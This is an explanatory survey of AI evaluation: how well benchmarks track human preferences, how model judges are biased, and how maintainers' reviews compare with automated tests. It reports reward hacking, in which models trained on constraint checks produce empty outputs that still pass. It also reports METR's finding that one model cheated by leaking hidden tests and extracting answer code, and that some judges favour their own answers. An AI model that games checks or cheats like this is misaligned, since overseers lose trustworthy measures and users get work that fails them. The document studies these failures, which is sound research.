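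### Ten models from the same starting point

The most informative recent comparison is *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten AI agents each trained the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. The researchers tested the assistants on 20 benchmarks. They also had people, online and at a conference on language models, ask their own questions and vote between anonymous responses. All ten assistants began with the same knowledge, so the differences between them came mostly from the later training, when developers try to teach a model to follow intent.

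Overall benchmark progress had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. With ten models, anything between −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance. The individual benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat responses, graded by a model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat responses, graded by a model | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science | 0.77 |
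| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, correlated with people's judgments. Some of that correlation probably reflects whether an assistant could finish an answer and follow a format, rather than how much science it knew. The marking program required each answer to end with a line in a set format. One assistant left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below what guessing would give. Another left it out of 1,335, often because it never finished reasoning, and scored 10.3%. People also ranked both assistants near the bottom.

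The mathematics tests have only about 30 problems each, so noise may explain part of their poor showing. Another plausible reason is that reasoning at great length can help an assistant solve hard problems but make it worse at answering ordinary questions. The assistant with the best AIME score, 66.7%, had learned to reason this way, and people ranked it eighth of ten. In 8.6% of its answers to voters, it used up the whole length limit on reasoning, and the site had to ask it for a final answer.

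Voters favored longer answers, which won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Correcting the ratings for length and formatting lowered the overall correlation only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.72.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training. With the same correction, eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's own chat version in the human ratings. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, and the correlation between the changes in ratings and in benchmark scores was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. One assistant gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a format the marking programs could read.

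Exam scores therefore seem most useful for telling a weak model from a much stronger one. Developers more often have to choose between two versions of the same model, and the scores are little help in predicting which version people will prefer.

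## Does meeting every checkable constraint mean the request was answered?

The programs that score responses on IFEval and IFBench check only the constraints, so a response can pass without answering the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, which Sangyeon Yoon, Wooseok Seo and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most direct study of this problem.

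### Two scores for the same response

Yoon and colleagues gave leading models the IFBench prompts and scored each response in two ways. The first was IFBench's usual score per prompt, with loose scoring. For the second, three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well the response answered the request. The judges ignored the added constraint and considered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The researchers then averaged their ratings.

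One prompt required the response to include exactly five numbers. Without this constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. With it, the model's whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. The model could easily have met the constraint by writing an explanation that contained five numbers.

All the models in this comparison answered well when given only the request. Adding a constraint lowered their quality scores, and the drop was largest for the models that met the most constraints. Models with higher constraint scores therefore tended to have lower quality scores.

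This pattern arises partly because a model that ignored every constraint would keep its high quality score, while a model that tried to meet them would have to change its response and might make it worse. So a low constraint score and a high quality score don't show that a model follows intent well. Counting the responses that both pass the check and answer the request would be more informative.

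### What a constraint checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. The probability of a response, given both the request and the constraint, is:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The bottom of the fraction is the same for every response, so it makes no difference to which response is best. Taking logarithms, the best response is the one with the highest value of:

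log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term concerns whether the response meets the constraint, which a program can check. The second is how probable the response would be if the model had seen only the request, and checking constraints gives no information about that.

In the example of the email declining Friday's meeting in at most 80 words, a polite email and a short soup recipe both meet the limit, so the first term is log 1 = 0 for each. If the model, given the request without the limit, would write that exact email once in a thousand attempts and the recipe once in a billion, the second terms are about −6.9 and −20.7. The email therefore scores much higher, although a word counter would score the two equally.

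The second term measures how typical a response is for that model, which isn't the same as how good it is. If a model often repeats a factual mistake, it will assign the mistake a high probability. The term is therefore a reasonable stand-in for quality only when the model already answers such requests well.

### Training on the checks

The gap matters more when developers use the checks for training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. When a prompt has several constraints, the reward is usually the fraction of them that the response meets.

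Yoon and colleagues trained small models this way on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. They used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2. Across these five settings, the average constraint score on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. Average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, and it fell in every setting.

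One user asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short, sensible explanation, which scored 7. After training, it wrote only "config", which scored 1. Both responses passed the check on repeated words. Another user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model put "!?!?" before each of the four names but didn't define any of them.

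This is reward hacking. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) proposes a training method to prevent it and credits the Tülu 3 project with the first study of the problem in instruction following.

Pyatkin and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they introduced IFBench. Training Tülu 3 on constraint checks raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, but its AlpacaEval score, which comes from a model judge, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its score on MMLU, an exam benchmark, fell only from 68.7 to 66.4, so a developer watching exam scores would have seen little sign of the damage. In an extreme case, a prompt contained a math problem about a flower shop and asked for at least 972 words, including "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeated the required words over and over and never solved the problem.

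Released models show signs of the same thing. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of models from Ai2's OLMo 3 family, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each pair, the later version had a higher constraint score and lower quality. But this training also covered other tasks, so the constraint checks may not have caused the whole drop in quality.

### Keeping the answer while training on the constraint

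The obvious remedy is to add the missing second term to the reward. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so Yoon and colleagues used the average for each token:

ℓ(y) = (1/n) × [log p(token 1 | x) + ... + log p(token n | x, earlier tokens)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the response. Rewarding high values of ℓ directly was meant to fix reward hacking, but it led to another kind. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive responses, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

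Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards values of ℓ within a range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. The researchers calculate ℓ for both responses as if the model had seen only the request. The value for the response with constraints, ℓ₀, is normally the lower limit, and the value for the other, ℓ₁, is the upper limit. A response written during training then gets:

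- the share of constraints it meets, if ℓ is below ℓ₀;
- that share plus 0.1, if ℓ is between the limits and it meets at least one constraint;
- nothing, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

Suppose the limits on ℓ are −1.5 and −0.8, and three responses all meet the only constraint. A one-word response with an ℓ of −5 scores 1, a normal answer at −1.2 scores 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.4 scores 0. The bonus for the normal answer is small, but the training method compares responses to the same prompt with one another, so it can still affect what the model learns.

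Across the five settings, CALIF produced an average constraint score of 34.64 and average quality of 4.59. Quality was slightly higher than before training, but the constraint score rose by less than half as much as it did with training on the checks alone. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning, show what each part of the method does:

| Training reward | Constraint score | Quality | Average length in tokens |
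|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus a direct reward for ℓ | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

A simpler precaution is to penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Yoon and colleagues strengthened this penalty until quality returned to 3.98, but by then the constraint score was only 23.00, so the training had achieved almost nothing.

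Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences, which scored every response that earned any reward from the checks. Responses that scored above 7, roughly the reward model's average, gained 1 point, and the rest lost 0.5. With this combined reward, Tülu 3 scored 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6 on AlpacaEval, recovering most of the lost AlpacaEval score and keeping about half of the IFEval gain. Its IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 after training on the checks alone.

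*VerIF* (2025) uses code to check requirements such as length and a reasoning model to check those that code can't. *STAIF* (2026) trains a model on the two kinds of requirement in separate stages.

CALIF's main attraction is that it doesn't need another model. On Tülu 3, a reward from a larger judge produced slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but a lower constraint score (26.89 against 29.78). The judge had an advantage on quality because its instructions during training matched those used for the final ratings.

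### Is the loss of quality real?

Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, and their training results rely on a single model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. A bias toward long responses may explain some of the drop in ratings, because training on the checks made responses shorter. But the repetitive responses in the table were more than three times as long as the originals and got the lowest rating, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length. Some failures are also clear without a judge, such as answering "config" when asked to explain a piece of code.

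The researchers also ran three other tests, including AdvancedIF, that grade responses against lists of criteria covering both the constraints and the substance of the answer. Training on the checks alone improved only 14 of 45 results, while CALIF improved 40. But the damage varied a lot between models. Training on the checks alone improved six of nine results for the larger Qwen3 model with written reasoning. All the models were small, so it's hard to say how much quality a leading model would lose.

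Another objection is that an odd constraint may make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary would almost certainly break that rule. They manually checked IFBench to exclude prompts where the request and the constraint were incompatible, but a constraint can still make a good answer harder to write. The judges in Yoon and colleagues' study also rated each response as an answer to the request alone, so they may have marked it down for oddities that the constraint required.

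This probably explains part of the drop among the leading models, but it can't explain all of the damage from training. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training, even though it had already shown that it could meet the constraint with a better answer. Quality fell by 2.05 points where the model had failed before training and passed afterwards, and some of that drop may come from the difficulty of meeting the constraint. The corresponding drop with CALIF was only 0.28 points, although CALIF turned fewer failures into passes and they may have been the easier ones.

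The AlpacaEval result is also hard to attribute to odd constraints, because AlpacaEval adds none to its requests. Training on the checks apparently made the model worse at answering ordinary requests.

### Cheating on longer tasks

Similar problems arise when a model works for hours on a piece of software and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises performance on such tasks with a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. To find it, researchers fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

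P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of a task, h is the time horizon and b is how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

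The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The curve can also magnify small changes in the success rate. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5, then a rise in the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 73% raises the log-odds by 1 and doubles the time horizon twice, to about 45 hours.

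METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is right for measuring whether the model did what it was asked, since a program that passes the tests without working is useless to someone who wants working software. It's less clearly right for measuring ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals.

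METR also cautions that how prompts and tasks are worded can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Code that passes its tests may not be what the people who asked for it wanted, even when the model didn't cheat. METR (2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model submits a change to the code, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it. In practice, a project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each change.

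The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted in the past. They approved only 68% of these, so they were either stricter than the original reviewers or somewhat inconsistent. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%:

adjusted rate = share of changes approved / 0.68

A model with 34% approval would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, though the benchmark's range of task lengths is too narrow for precise estimates.

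Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, so the tests had missed errors in the explicit task. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Those standards resemble the unstated requirements of an email, because a maintainer who asks for a fix also expects code that others can maintain.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had reported similar problems in a smaller study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's changes, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to use. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had incomplete or incorrect documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average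 to complete the tasks, so a developer could still save time by starting from such a change.

These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. METR found only weak evidence that performance under human review was improving more slowly than performance on the tests.

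Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems, but the sample wasn't random.

Counting how many of a model's changes real projects accept is not an adequate substitute for the special reviews, because projects reject changes for many reasons that have little to do with their quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected changes from AI agents and found that many never got a meaningful human review. Others duplicated existing work, and a few had titles such as "testing DO NOT MERGE". *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 changes and concluded that acceptance and rejection alone are not enough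 to assess an agent. METR's study avoids much of this problem because it paid the maintainers to review each change and give a reason for rejecting it.

For some work, nobody can write a useful automatic test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, the update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models continued to improve quickly on tasks with automatic checks, but those gains are weak evidence that they can do work whose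 quality only an expert can judge.

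## How far can a model judge stand in for people?

When no answer key or program can assess a piece of work and experts cost too much, developers usually ask a model to judge it. The best early evidence for this practice came in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons. Model judges have improved since then, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench 350 comparisons with an objectively correct choice, and RewardBench 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

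### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.51

The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people on 84.9% of comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.511. Every other judge had a similar gap. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly exaggerates how good judges are, because it includes agreement by chance.

Chance can't explain the whole gap. With two equally common labels, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be:

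(0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.70

Norman and colleagues assume three equally common labels (A, B and tie), which makes the problem worse. Chance agreement is then one third, and kappa would be about 0.77.

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The match rate leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them. Suppose people choose A in 40 comparisons, B in 40 and a tie in 20. Suppose also that a judge never calls a tie, chooses A and B equally often, and matches people on 85% of the 80 comparisons that had a winner. It then agrees with people on 68 of the 100 comparisons. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.47, which is close to the published values.

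This is an inference from the published figures, but other results fit it. RewardBench has no ties, and Gemini's 95.6% match rate there should give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. GPT-4's agreement with people in 2023 also fell from 85% to 66% when ties were included. The three judges in *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, agreed with one another on 82% to 91% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% to 76% when they were included. JudgeBench fits less well, because Gemini's 96.4% match rate should give a kappa of 0.93 but the reported figure is 0.841. Something else must also lower kappa on that benchmark.

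Much of the disagreement behind the kappa of 0.511 is about whether two responses are equally good, so the figure doesn't mean that the judge chooses badly when people see a clear difference. Disagreement about ties does little harm to a ranking unless the judge consistently breaks them in favour of, say, longer responses or responses it wrote itself.

### The best judge depends on the test

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, and the judges ranked in quite a different order. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

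Three generations of OpenAI models show how little MT-Bench can detect:

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |

The newer models are much better at finding the correct response but no better at predicting which response people prefer. One plausible reason is that people disagree so often on MT-Bench that a judge can't do much better. An evaluator who wants to know whether a medical explanation is correct should therefore look at a judge's JudgeBench score. MT-Bench would be little help in choosing among the better judges for a test of emails.

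Norman and colleagues turned off or limited written reasoning to make the judges comparable. Judges that reason before deciding may do better, especially on mathematics and coding.

### The order of the responses

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour the response it sees first, or the one it sees second. To measure this, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and calculated:

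position bias = |share of comparisons won by the first response − 0.5|

A judge that ignores the order should choose the first response half the time, for a bias of zero. The lowest figure was 0.002, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest was 0.192, for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. They also recorded how often swapping the responses changed the verdict, and how well each judge agreed with itself when it saw the same comparisons again:

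| Judge | Position bias | Agreement with itself | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
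| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts of any judge when comparisons were repeated, but it also had the most position bias. A developer who checked only consistency would think it was excellent.

Ties may also distort the bias figures. If swapping the two responses changes 18.9% of a judge's verdicts, the first response can win at most about 59% of comparisons, even if the judge picks it in both orders every time a verdict changes. That is a bias of 0.09, half of what the table gives for Qwen 3 8B. Verdicts of "tie" could account for the difference, since they reduce the share won by the first response. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and by that measure the best judges of 2026 have almost no position bias.

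MT-Bench corrects for position bias by judging each pair of responses twice, in swapped order, and counting a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and doesn't always help. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. This may be because a tie counts as wrong when one response is better.

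### Length

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that GPT-4 preferred the longer of two answers of similar quality, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). AlpacaEval corrects for length because of this bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in 21 newer judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

This is lower than one would expect even from a fair judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that uses only surface features of two responses, such as length, punctuation and formatting. It correctly predicted 67.4% of people's choices on MT-Bench. If length helps predict what people choose, and judges agree with people about 85% of the time, the judges' verdicts should correlate with length at least a little.

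Experiments that add padding to a response test for length bias more directly, and they still find it in some judges. *Judging the Judges* tested five models. Three, including a Llama model, tended to prefer the padded version, Claude tended to prefer the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually chose the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete, so they weren't judging on length alone. It makes sense to pad a few responses and check which versions a particular judge prefers.

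The best judges' 85% agreement with people is less impressive next to the 67% that the surface predictor can reach using only length and formatting. Guessing would match people half the time, so in principle about half of the best judges' advantage over guessing could come from features that don't depend on what the response means. RewardBench has a similar weakness. Its designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer response, and as a result, always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time.

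### Judges and their own answers

A company that grades its own models with one of those models needs to know whether the judge favours them. Favouritism is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate favouritism from differences in answer quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests whether model judges favor their own answers by comparing the judges with one another. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer. All eight judges did this, including two Qwen models whose answers were clearly the worst. Knowing which model had written an answer didn't explain the effect. A judge may also share the misconceptions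 in its own answer and so approve a mistake that a different model would catch.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in 20 models. Eight favoured their own responses, nine marked them down, and three had no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own responses down the most. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a biased judge will favour its own responses.

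The bias can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that can process images. When models built on Qwen scored one another, the judge favoured the related model in nine of the 12 pairings. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persists even when judges assess one criterion at a time. The effect was stronger when the judge recognised a response as its own.

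Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. A developer comparing models from several companies may need more than one judge, since each judge will be related to one of the models being compared.

### Changing the judge

Companies regularly retire old models, so a developer who relies on one as a judge will eventually have to replace it. The tested models' scores may then change even though their responses haven't.

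*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared the rankings produced by four judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models. It measured their similarity with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of ranked models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

On Arena-Hard, tau between two judges' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. A tau of 0.42 means the two judges put 29% of the pairs of models in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval, tau was at least 0.87, so any two judges disagreed about at most 6.5% of pairs. Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above a large Qwen model on Arena-Hard, which may be self-preference. However, some of the responses were cut short, and the results are sensitive to that.

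A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of human-labelled examples. Only two of the 18 single-step upgrades they tested statistically produced a reliable gain, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to the next (4 billion). On LLMBar, this step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and no judge was best on all four sets.

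Two judges with similar accuracy may be wrong about different responses, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also describes a release of a Mistral model in which the scores broke down while the written explanations remained sound. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the problem. When a developer replaces a judge, it is safest to regrade the old responses with the new one, so that all the scores come from the same judge.

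Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote helps less than one might hope, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If a judge were right 70% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the majority of five votes would be right 84% of the time. But Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 or more between the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes on LLMBar (1 would mean that the votes were always wrong together). Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have, so combining models from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem.

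### Does the judge notice when the meaning changes?

A judge that gave every email 7 out of 10 would have no position bias, no length bias and perfect reliability. It would also be useless. Chen and colleagues therefore measured two things:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

Researchers tested how well seven model judges could tell whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, the original claim might be that a method may improve performance in one river basin. A harmless edit changes the tone, formatting or word order. A meaningful edit makes the claim broader, such as by extending it to all basins, or stronger, such as by deleting "may". A good judge needs to do well at both ignoring harmless edits and detecting meaningful ones.

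Three people compared the sentences without knowing which one had been edited. The researchers kept a meaningful edit only if most of the three agreed that the edited sentence claimed more. Each judge then scored the sentences. To make the judges comparable, the researchers set the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable scores so that each judge's verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits.

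On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on the largest share of meaningful edits (56.1%) and Llama 4 Scout on the smallest (9.3%). Judges changed their verdict more often when an edit made a claim broader (38.3%) than when it made one stronger (26.2%). When an edit removed a hedge such as "may", they changed their verdict only 21.0% of the time.

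This weakness would matter for ordinary requests. If a user asks for a message declining a meeting, a judge that overlooks words like "may" could pass both "I won't be able to join on Friday" and "I may not be able to join on Friday," although the second doesn't decline.

The seven judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, so leading models may do considerably better. The test also covers only one kind of judgment. But *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medicine, reports a similar result for a stronger model. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 for the original concepts and 0.24 for altered ones.

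Usami, Hara and colleagues found in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) that a judge's overall score can also hide a weakness in judging instruction following. They tested a Qwen model on 485 comparisons from a newer version of RewardBench, and it met their standard overall. But in the category that tests precise instructions, it chose the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons when its prompt told it to be strict. Ties counted as misses, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it is still a poor result for measuring instruction following. They also note that model judges have given high scores to responses with no real content.

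### When two ratings are both reasonable

All these agreement figures are based on the assumption that the human label is right. But for many requests, more than one label is defensible, as with the one-word email "No."

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such tasks indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Evaluators usually make each rater pick one option and treat the majority's choice as correct. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every option they consider reasonable, and call the selected options a *response set*.

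Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that matters for evaluating a model judge. Suppose half the raters think the response "No." is definitely suitable and half think it definitely isn't. Their forced choices split evenly. The choices would also split evenly if every rater thought "suitable" and "unsuitable" were both reasonable and picked one at random. A judge that answers "suitable" contradicts half the raters in the first case and nobody in the second, but no statistical method can tell the two cases apart from the forced choices alone. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no mistakes, the sets of answers they consider reasonable can be recovered from forced choices only when the options include one for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "both are reasonable" is enough.

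They then tested whether this affects which judge an evaluator would choose, using human ratings of toxic comments and five commercial models as judges. The existing data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who hadn't called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. When they assumed 30%, the usual method picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed with the raters about whether to remove a comment 55% of the time, while another judge agreed 84% of the time. When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method picked the best judge. The size of the problem in practice therefore depends on how often raters would accept both labels, which few evaluators have measured.

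### Are people the right standard?

Researchers usually justify a judge by showing that its scores track human ratings, which is known as convergent validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that this proves little if the human ratings don't measure the right thing. Earlier reviews of how people evaluate generated text found vague instructions, missing definitions and little agreement about what terms such as "fluency" meant.

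Their example is SummEval, a widely used set of summaries with human ratings. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Their instructions defined fluency as how well written and grammatical the individual sentences were. Three later papers used these ratings to test model judges. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but added a confusing reference to "disfluency" and also tried a scale of 1 to 100. The third gave no definition. The people and the model judges were partly answering different questions, so it's hard to say what a correlation between their scores means.

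The objection is fair, but it applies to any use of human ratings, including a test with no model judge. It's a reason to write better instructions for both human and model graders. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for documenting an evaluation that uses a model judge. They cover what the evaluator wants to measure, who defined the criteria, what those criteria miss, and which version of the judge produced the scores.

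Defenders of model judges have a simpler reply, which is that a judge needs to agree with people only about as well as people agree with each other. Several recent studies used this standard. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect research integrity, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looks for undesirable patterns in their responses, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) grades the laws they propose. Yang and colleagues made the same comparison for PandaLM, a set of general requests, and Judge's Verdict, a set of answers to technical questions. The kappas were:

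| Study | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *SciIntBench* | 0.857 and 0.868 (two judges) | 0.852 to 0.894 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (validity of the law) | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Yang and colleagues, PandaLM | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| Yang and colleagues, Judge's Verdict | 0.620 | 0.562 |

In most rows the judge is close to the human range, though on PandaLM it falls well short. The *SciIntBench* comparison somewhat favours the judges, because it compares them with the majority view of three people, which is easier to agree with, but compares the people with each other one at a time. GPT-4 has the same advantage on MT-Bench. *EUDAIMONIA* compares individuals in both columns, and the judge still does nearly as well as the people. *DeepSurvey* (2026) replaced one member of a panel of human experts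 with a model, and the panel's chance-corrected agreement fell only from 0.658 to 0.640.

The case for using a model judge is convincing for narrow questions with clear instructions, such as whether a response breaks a particular rule. It's weaker in general, because a model and a person who agree equally often with other people may still make different kinds of mistakes. One hired reader may like long emails and another short ones, so their preferences partly cancel out, but if a single model grades every response, its preferences affect the whole ranking.

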